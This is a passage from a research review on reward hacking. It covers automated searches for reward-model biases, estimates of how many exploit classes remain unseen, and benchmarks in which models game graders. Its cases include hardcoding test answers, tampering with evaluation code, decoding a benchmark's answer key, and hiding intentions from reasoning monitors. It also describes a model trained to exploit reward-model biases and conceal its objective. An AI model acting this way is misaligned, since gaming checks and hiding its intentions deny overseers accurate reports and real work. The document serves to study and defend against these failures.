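J(A) = share of pairs in which a separate judge preferred the version with A

The separate judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a tie counted as half a win. A feature is a bias if it raises the reward (R(A) > 0) but the separate judge usually prefers the version without it (J(A) < 0.5).

The search covered 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had four steps:

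1. A language model read sampled responses with their rewards and proposed features that seemed more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, so that it would be less likely to repeat ones it had read about.
2. The program measured R and J for each feature, kept the most promising ones, and asked a language model for variations on them. It repeated this several times.
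3. The remaining features had to pass a test on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting and a statistical correction for the number of features tested.
4. The researchers removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't consider undesirable.

This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On another set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a stricter significance test for both the reward model and the separate judge.

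### Old and new biases among the candidates

Several of the 17 candidates are of familiar types, including writing long paragraphs where short, punchy lines would suit the task, using technical terms from psychology, and telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance is a sign of responsible skepticism.

Other exploits involved the content of the response rather than its presentation, and would not fit under length, style, sycophancy or injected instructions. They included an unsourced quotation attributed to an official, a false claim to have searched for news, and, for users who wanted help with something unethical, an account of the mistakes that get people caught.

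The quotations were part of a broader weakness. The researchers also tested a more general description, which covered any false but plausible detail about an event that never happened. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the response containing them only 16% of the time. An automated search can therefore list several narrow biases that a developer would count as one. Earlier research had found that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate, so invented detail was not a complete surprise.

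The strangest discovery was that extra spaces between words could raise the reward. The search reached it by an indirect route:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward, R | Preferred by Claude, J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

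One sampled response happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed typos as a feature. The reward model penalized typos, and penalized repeated words even more, but another variation on the idea raised the reward. Without that typo, the search might never have found the bias.

Extra spaces would probably count as a separate class of exploit under most rules. Fixes for length or flattery wouldn't stop them, and few people would have predicted them. The exploit is also trivial to fix, because a program can delete surplus spaces before the judge reads the response. Finding it didn't require training any policy against the judge, let alone a strong one.

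A more persistent search seemed to find more. The researchers compared three searches that proposed the same total number of features in one, three or five rounds. The five-round search did best and the one-round search did worst on a measure that combines the strength of the biases with how different their descriptions are. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran each search only once and only six topics produced any biases.

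### How much the search could have missed

To estimate recall, the share of real biases that a search finds, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted three biases, toward an agreeable opening word, section headers and lists. They used one reward model to produce both the reward and the separate judge's score. When a response had the feature, they added a fixed bonus to the reward and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to imitate the influence of everything else in a response.

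The language model could still propose the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the sampled responses included a fair number with the feature and a fair number without it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each condition had only ten trials, so the individual rates are very uncertain, and the researchers give no overall recall rate.

The test covered only the first step of the search, and all three planted biases were of familiar kinds. It supports the researchers' view that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread bias. It is much weaker evidence that they haven't missed biases involving rare features, which matter most here because a new kind of exploit is likely to be something ordinary responses almost never contain. Later rounds can find rare features by variation, as they did with the extra spaces, but nobody measured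 how reliably this works.

The extra-spaces bias suggests that the search had limited recall. When the researchers tested this bias on all 20 topics, it appeared in most of those that called for conversational text, but the final list includes it under only one, questions about the assistant's political opinions. Unless removing duplicates hid other finds, the search missed the bias in most of the topics where it existed.

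A policy may never exploit some of these biases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the text they tested may be very far from what policies normally write, and policies probably almost never write triple spaces.

### A second automated search

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the addition raised the reward and the removal lowered it, and they trained the models to produce more explanations like those that passed. Even after this training, fewer than half of the explanations passed.

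From 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six ways in which a response might gain undeserved reward:

- repeating the same content at greater length
- using more formal or technical language
- restating the details of the user's question
- mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

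Most of these exploits are forms of length or style. The last, an unexplained percentage, is more interesting because Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty. A percentage may work differently from a plain admission of doubt because it makes the writer sound careful and expert.

The second search mostly found familiar biases, which is some evidence that the list of exploits is short. But the researchers had trained the explainer partly on data sets about known reward hacking, including the one that Bharadwaj and colleagues built around five known biases, so its training had covered the kinds of bias it later found. Fifty pairs of ordinary responses are also unlikely to contain anything very unusual.

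The researchers then trained RM-Mistral-7B to resist the six mechanisms. Its accuracy on Liu and colleagues' benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the six mechanisms. Making the judge better in general had also provided much of the benefit of a targeted repair for near-empty answers.

### Whether these discoveries required strength

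Zhang and colleagues used policies of about 8 billion parameters to find meaningless text that leading reward models score above answers by GPT-5. This text is the best candidate for an exploit that only optimization could reveal, because random text scored very low, and someone who tested only random text would have concluded that the reward models were safe.

That comparison is between no optimization and a lot of it, with policies of about the same size. It shows that optimization can find exploits that random testing misses, but not that a more capable policy would find further kinds of exploits. The researchers also extended the search beyond readable language, so the policies could produce a wider range of outputs than in ordinary training.

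The case for attributing the other discoveries to stronger optimizers is even weaker. People found sycophancy and planted instructions by thinking about judges and testing their ideas. A small policy found near-empty answers during ordinary training, and a language model found the extra spaces by following up a typing error. We could attribute these discoveries to greater strength only if we had evidence that weaker optimizers had searched the same judge thoroughly and failed. No such evidence exists, and a weaker optimizer would probably have succeeded in most cases.

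The history does show that the published lists were incomplete. A developer who had repaired a judge against every bias known in 2023 would have had no particular protection against planted verdicts or near-empty answers. This is a practical problem for anyone who relies on a list, but the number of exploit classes could still be fixed, with researchers gradually uncovering them. In that case too, the list would grow for years before it stopped.

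### Estimating how many classes remain unseen

Biologists face a similar problem when they collect insects and want to know how many species they have missed. The best clue is the number of species that turn up only once. If that number is high in a large sample, the biologists have probably missed others.

The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of classes seen exactly once, the *Good–Turing* estimate is

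chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen class ≈ f₁ / n.

A later estimate, *Chao1*, is named after the statistician Anne Chao. It also uses f₂, the number of classes seen exactly twice, and S, the number seen at all:

total number of classes ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂).

Chao1 is best read as a minimum, because a sample contains little information about extremely rare classes.

In an invented example, researchers train a weaker policy and a stronger policy against a judge, each in 60 independent runs. In every run, one exploit eventually takes over, and the researchers record its class.

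| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 60 |
| Classes seen | 8 | 13 |
| Classes seen once | 2 | 6 |
| Classes seen twice | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that the next run shows an unseen class | 2/60, or about 3% | 6/60, or 10% |
| Estimated total | 8 + 4/4 = 9 | 13 + 36/6 = 19 |

The researchers have probably seen nearly every class of exploit that the weaker policy tends to produce, while perhaps a third of the stronger policy's classes remain undiscovered. The estimate of 9 covers only the classes that runs with the weaker policy can reach, so the 13 already found with the stronger policy don't show that it is wrong.

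Sixty runs are too few to be confident that the list is growing, even though the example seems to support this clearly. By a standard approximation, the difference between 3% and 10% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as large as the difference. The estimated totals can also change noticeably with a single run. If one of the classes that the stronger policy showed once had appeared a second time, replacing a run with one of the common classes, that policy's estimated total would fall from 19 to about 16.

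Interpreting even a reliable difference would require annotators to sort both policies' exploits by the same rule, preferably without knowing which policy produced each output. Researchers would also have to seed the weaker policy with the additional exploits to rule out a mere difference in habits.

### Why to count runs instead of responses

Counting responses gives a much larger number than counting runs. With 256 responses per step, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a run of 300 steps produces 76,800 responses, and 60 runs produce more than 4.6 million.

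But the responses in a run aren't independent, because training makes the policy repeat an exploit once it earns a reward. A class of exploit that takes over only one run out of 60 may still appear in tens of thousands of responses, so it wouldn't count as seen once. With few or no classes seen only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that they had found every class.

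A run is a better unit because each one starts afresh. But runs that begin from the same policy share its tendencies, so the estimate applies only to that starting policy, judge and training method. If researchers record only the exploit that becomes dominant in each run, they may never see one that is always displaced by a more common exploit.

### When the estimates fail

Both formulas assume that every observation comes from the same fixed set of probabilities. Published discoveries badly violate this assumption because researchers select them for being new. Someone who finds another judge that rewards padding has little to publish. If six papers each report a different exploit, f₁ and n are both 6, and the Good–Turing estimate gives a 100% chance that the next discovery will be new, regardless of how many kinds remain undiscovered.

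Deliberate searches have the same problem. A tester who avoids known exploits, or a program that discards duplicates, will mostly find classes of exploit that appear only once. An estimate based on those counts depends more on how the search was instructed than on how many weaknesses the judge has.

Repairs change how likely each exploit is to appear. Suppose the developer blocks the most common exploit after 30 of the 60 runs. Other exploits can then replace it, as in the blocking experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A class that appeared once in all 60 runs might be rare, or it might have become common shortly before the experiment ended.

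To use these estimates on a judge under repair, researchers would have to freeze each version, do a new set of independent training runs against it, and calculate the estimates for that version alone. If the estimated total fell with each repair until almost no run produced an exploit, the repairs would be exhausting the exploits that policy could find. If the total stayed level through many repairs, new classes of exploit would be appearing as quickly as developers removed old ones.

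## What more capable language models do to their graders

Developers and outside evaluators have tested whether many language models, including some of the most capable, exploit their graders. They mostly report how often a model does so, sometimes how elaborate its exploits are, and rarely how many kinds it uses. A stronger model might cheat on fewer tasks than a weaker one, take more steps when it does cheat, and still use a familiar kind of exploit.

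Most of the graders in these tests are ordinary programs, such as test suites, rather than learned judges. This affects what kinds of cheating are possible more than how often models cheat.

### Whether stronger models exploit graders more often

The clearest evidence that they do so less often comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench* (a different team from the one that studied near-empty answers). They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination. The measure of exploitation was

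gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between the two pass rates.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports no such trend. It gave 13 models a command line and a set of data and programming tasks, and recorded how often each took an illegitimate shortcut. The rate ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Across the 13 models, shortcut rates were only weakly correlated with success rates (about 0.26), and some of that correlation may arise because a shortcut can itself produce a correct answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 had similar success rates, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their shortcut rates were 0% and 11.8%.

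Training seems to matter more. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, appeared in all four groups of tasks. OpenAI's models followed the same pattern, with a rate of 0.9% for GPT-4o and between 6.8% and 11.8% for the company's four reasoning models. However, neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 12 newer models played 21 text games in which the researchers had planted ways to cheat. The models' average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% of sessions for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between how often models cheated and how often they won honestly was about 0.33, but it falls to 0.08 without the weakest model.

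*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds mixed evidence on frequency. Two of its sources point the opposite way from SpecBench: a report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and ImpossibleBench, whose tests no honest solution can pass.

| Test | What counts as exploitation | Result for more capable models |
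|---|---|---|
| SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Smaller gaps |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Shortcuts that match a set of logging rules | No clear trend, but higher rates in models trained mainly by reinforcement learning |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Use of a planted way to cheat | No clear trend |
| Cursor's report, according to Rogero | Retrieving a known solution instead of working it out | Generally higher rates, except among GPT models |
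| ImpossibleBench, according to Rogero | Passing a test that can't be passed honestly | Generally higher rates, except among Claude models |

### Why the results conflict

SpecBench's gap measures inability as well as exploitation. In one task, an agent building a database wrote separate code for each type of query. Each piece worked when tested separately, so the program passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones because the pieces couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this agent wasn't deliberately cheating. When they inspected a range of programs, they found deliberate exploits were rare, and that weaker models mainly produced more programs whose features didn't work together. The smaller gaps of stronger models may therefore mostly reflect better programming.

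They also showed the agents tests that combined several features. If the gap came only from aiming at the visible tests, this should have closed it. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database. But it rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and it barely changed for several other tasks, apparently because the agents couldn't get the combinations to work.

Task difficulty explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution to these took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. It also jumped when a chain of tasks reached five steps, the first length that included a result the agent couldn't check for itself.

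In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models opened a file containing the answer to a word game less often as the researchers made it harder to reach. At the easiest level, the researchers told the model where the file was. At the hardest, they encrypted it and hid it among decoys. Two of the five models always used the file when they knew its location and never used it otherwise.

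Both results suggest that models cheat more when cheating saves more work, which fits the effect of hard prompts in GRPO training. A stronger model could therefore look more honest than its predecessor on an old benchmark that is now easy, but less honest on the harder tasks it is actually used for.

This may be why results for similar models differ so much. Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts in the standard tasks of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. But its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to exploit the grader in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode, according to a report Rogero cites from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

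### More elaborate exploits

Rogero is more confident that exploits become more sophisticated as models improve. The review begins with a simulated boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing a race. In a March 2026 case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key online and decoded it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts of this kind and sixteen failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models went further and attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on tests.

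These cases show that recent models can carry out long exploits, but they are a poor measure of a trend because the review picks out striking cases and the tasks changed along with the models. The boat could only steer, while Claude could search the web and run programs.

An elaborate exploit may also belong to a known class. In one run, o3 copied an answer file from a nearby folder in two tool calls. Identifying a benchmark and decoding its answer key takes many more, but in both cases the model obtains the answer without doing the work. Both would count as *leakage* in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

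Repairs can also make exploits longer. When the Qwen team blocked certain commands that agents used to find solutions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, the agents tried other commands. Each workaround may take more skill than the last, but cutting off access to the site would stop them all.

Capable models don't necessarily choose elaborate exploits either. One SpecBench task asked for a working C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead submitted a 2,900-line program that recognized the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. The program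 was long, but hardcoding answers is a simple exploit that was already well known.

The compiler also shows that a model can have a small average gap and still occasionally submit something worthless that looks nearly perfect to the grader.

### Different styles with the same tools

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes closest to comparing kinds of exploit across capable models, because it sorts every exploit into one of six categories:

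- *Leakage*: using answers or other information that wasn't meant to be part of the task
- *Tampering*: changing the code or data that the evaluation relies on
- *Sequence manipulation*: skipping required steps and forging their results
- *Proxy gaming*: satisfying a superficial check, such as the format of a file
- *Special-casing*: writing code that works only for the visible tests
- *Denial of evaluation*: trying to stop the grader from working

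Models differed in which exploits they used most. The four models with rates between 0.6% and 0.9% mainly used leakage, while o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero mainly used sequence manipulation and tampering. All had the same tools, so access to new actions can't explain the difference.

These reasoning models did not necessarily acquire new kinds of exploit, since a model that rarely cheats has few chances to show its range. The published confidence intervals imply about 275 scored runs per model, which gives about 38 exploits for R1-Zero but only about two for DeepSeek-V3, too few to fall into more than two main categories.

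Comparing the range of two models' exploits fairly requires equal numbers of exploits from each. Suppose that 30% of R1-Zero's exploits were tampering. Two exploits drawn at random from its total would include no tampering 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. V3's rare tampering is therefore weak evidence about whether it would tamper in a larger sample. The mix of exploits probably does differ between the two groups, since all four low-rate models favored leakage, but it is much less clear whether the *number* of kinds differs.

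If a run fits several categories, the scoring rules choose its main one by a fixed order of priority, in which tampering comes before sequence manipulation and sequence manipulation before leakage. A run in which a model reads leaked answers and also alters a test therefore counts mainly as tampering. The six categories were set before the runs, as were TRACE's finer categories for coding exploits, so neither list could grow during testing.

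In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that cheated more often did not always use more methods. The paper planted four ways to cheat: a file containing the solution, a bug in the game, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a way to insert text into what the opponent reads. GPT-5.4 cheated slightly less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini (8.5% against 10.0%), but it used three of the four methods, while GPT-5.4 mini used only the bug.

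This pattern seems to fit the growth argument, but it depends on very few cases. GPT-5.4 used two of its three methods at a rate of 2.9% each, or one session in 35. Four of the 12 models used every method, but their average rates were fairly high, between 19.0% and 25.9%, so they also had more opportunities to show variety. The program could record only the four planted methods, so it could not have shown a model using a fifth.

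Models also tended to repeat themselves. In a separate experiment, three models played ten rounds of the word game in a row, with memory of earlier rounds. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in the same session. Counting the exploits in one session may therefore be a poor way to estimate how many kinds the model knows.

Attempts to block these exploits provide some evidence that the exploits have only a few causes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested four general precautions: limiting which files the model could read, varying intermediate outputs, checking each step, and protecting the grader. Together, they reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). No single precaution reduced the exploit rate by more than 42%. But no model was trained against the protected version, so the test doesn't show what further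 optimization would find.

### Do exploits escalate with capability?

Wang and colleagues argue that exploits do change in kind as policies become more capable. Their four levels come with different typical settings:

| Level | Example | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Padding an answer | Training on human or AI preferences |
| Representation | Inventing reasoning to support a guess | Reasoning tasks with a checked answer |
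| Evaluator | Manipulating the judge | Grading by a learned judge |
| Environment | Rewriting a test | Agents with tools |

The differences in setting are a problem for the claim about capability, because moving from one level to the next usually changes the grader and the available actions as well as the policy. A mediocre policy with access to the test file might rewrite a test, which even a highly capable policy can't do if it can only submit text. Wang and colleagues themselves connect the environment level to the wider range of actions that agents have.

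Separating the two explanations requires changing one thing at a time, as Pan and colleagues did in most of their simulations by changing the size of the network but not its reward or actions. The 13 language models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* had identical tools, and those that tampered most were not consistently the most successful at the tasks. Restricting only file access, with the same models, reduced the exploit rate by about 37%. So for exploits of the environment, the evidence points more to access and training than to general capability.

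Exploits of the evaluator are more likely to depend on capability, because they can consist of text alone. Wang and colleagues describe a phase transition in which the policy begins to treat the judge as something it can manipulate. A policy might need considerable ability to infer that a judge exists and predict what it responds to. Writing the text is easier, since the 1.5-billion-parameter policy that Lyu and colleagues trained could imitate a system message after seeing examples. If there is a capability threshold, it is probably for working out what to write without examples.

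Greater capability can also strengthen exploits at the lowest level instead of replacing them. Wang and colleagues cite Beacon, a test of 12 models in which larger models were more sycophantic. They attribute this to better reasoners' ability to infer more accurately what the user believes and reflect it back. This would make a known family of exploits more effective without adding a new class.

### Teaching a model about its judge

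A model that knows what its judge rewards could use an exploit for which it had never received a reward. Anthropic researchers created such a model to test whether auditors could discover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The training had three stages:

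1. The model read artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, whatever the dish.
2. The researchers trained it to prefer responses that exploited many of these biases. They left five biases out of this stage and tried to remove every example in which one of the five was used or could have been used.
3. They trained it to hide its objective when questioned.

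In the second stage, another language model counted the biases that both applied to the situation and appeared in the response, and this count was the response's reward. The researchers then tested five of the trained biases and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each.

The model exploited the held-out biases, and the second stage made it do so more often when the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which contrasts high-reward responses with low-reward ones. When they instead trained the model only to imitate high-reward responses, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but the response didn't use it, and that imitating these examples taught the model to ignore the held-out biases.

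The model had read about all of the held-out biases in the first stage, so they were new only to the second. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which a news article in the prompt described a preference the model hadn't read about before. They compared how often the model followed this preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when it attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. The Llama model showed only a small difference, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In a version based on Anthropic's Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points during training.

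None of these tests required the model to discover a bias, because the documents or the article described each one. The tests also didn't use a real reward model with these biases. The held-out exploits wouldn't count as qualitatively new, since anyone with the documents could have predicted them.

Exposure, as Lyu and colleagues measure it, starts from how often a policy already produces an exploit, and training then reinforces whatever the judge accepts. In this experiment, however, the model became more likely to use exploits that this stage of training had never rewarded. If a developer blocked one exploit, such a policy could immediately switch to another it had learned about, without first having to produce it by chance.

 

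The classes of exploit also become harder to count. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several very different biases, including biases toward recommending films, quoting countries' populations, using unnecessary decimal places and encouraging people to vote. These exploits may therefore share a single cause within the policy, which could produce an exploit for each bias the policy has learned about. But the judge might need a separate repair for each bias, since a judge that stops overvaluing film recommendations may still overvalue decimal places.

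Ordinary training may encourage the same habit. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, fine-tuned o3 to hold certain beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favored what the grader would reward, increasingly so as training progressed. Neither experiment shows whether a policy can work out a grader's unknown bias from the scores alone.

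### Two cases with a learned judge

Most of the 2026 cases in Rogero's review involve tests, answer keys or scoring code. One exception involved a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of those responses to fine-tune later models, and the habit spread.

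Few people would have predicted goblins, but the exploit has the same form as the exploits involving favored words in the CHERRL experiments. A program that flags any word whose use rises unusually fast during training could catch it without knowing the word in advance. Some of the most widely used models learned this exploit, but it required no planning, and a very small model could have learned it too.

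The other case concerns monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, often presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. These rationales make monitoring useful, but if developers include the monitor's verdict in the reward, the monitor becomes a judge that the policy can exploit. Rogero cites research in which models trained this way learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

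Concealment doesn't fit easily under length, style, sycophancy or injected instructions, so it is a better candidate for a new class of exploit than the goblins. It was still fairly predictable, because penalizing visible signs of cheating also rewards hiding them. It also became possible only when developers added a judge that read the reasoning, so greater capability may not have caused it.

### How far results from test suites apply to judges

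A policy can often read a grading program, which makes the program's faults easier to find. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that checked its submission, saw that the code never opened a required file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. A policy normally can't inspect a reward model this way, so it has to learn the model's faults from rewards or from general knowledge about judges. Tests with readable graders may therefore exaggerate how quickly a policy would find the faults of a learned judge.

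These tests also leave out much of what makes learned judges vulnerable. Flattery and a confident tone have no effect on a program that compares two numbers. Persuasive skill wouldn't help a model in most of these tests, so they can't show whether stronger models find new ways to persuade a judge.

The results on when models cheat probably apply more widely than the results on how they cheat. A shortcut saves effort whether a program or a language model does the grading, so harder tasks should make cheating more attractive with either. But easy tasks may offer less protection against cheating when the judge is a learned model, because many reward models have no practical ceiling on the score.
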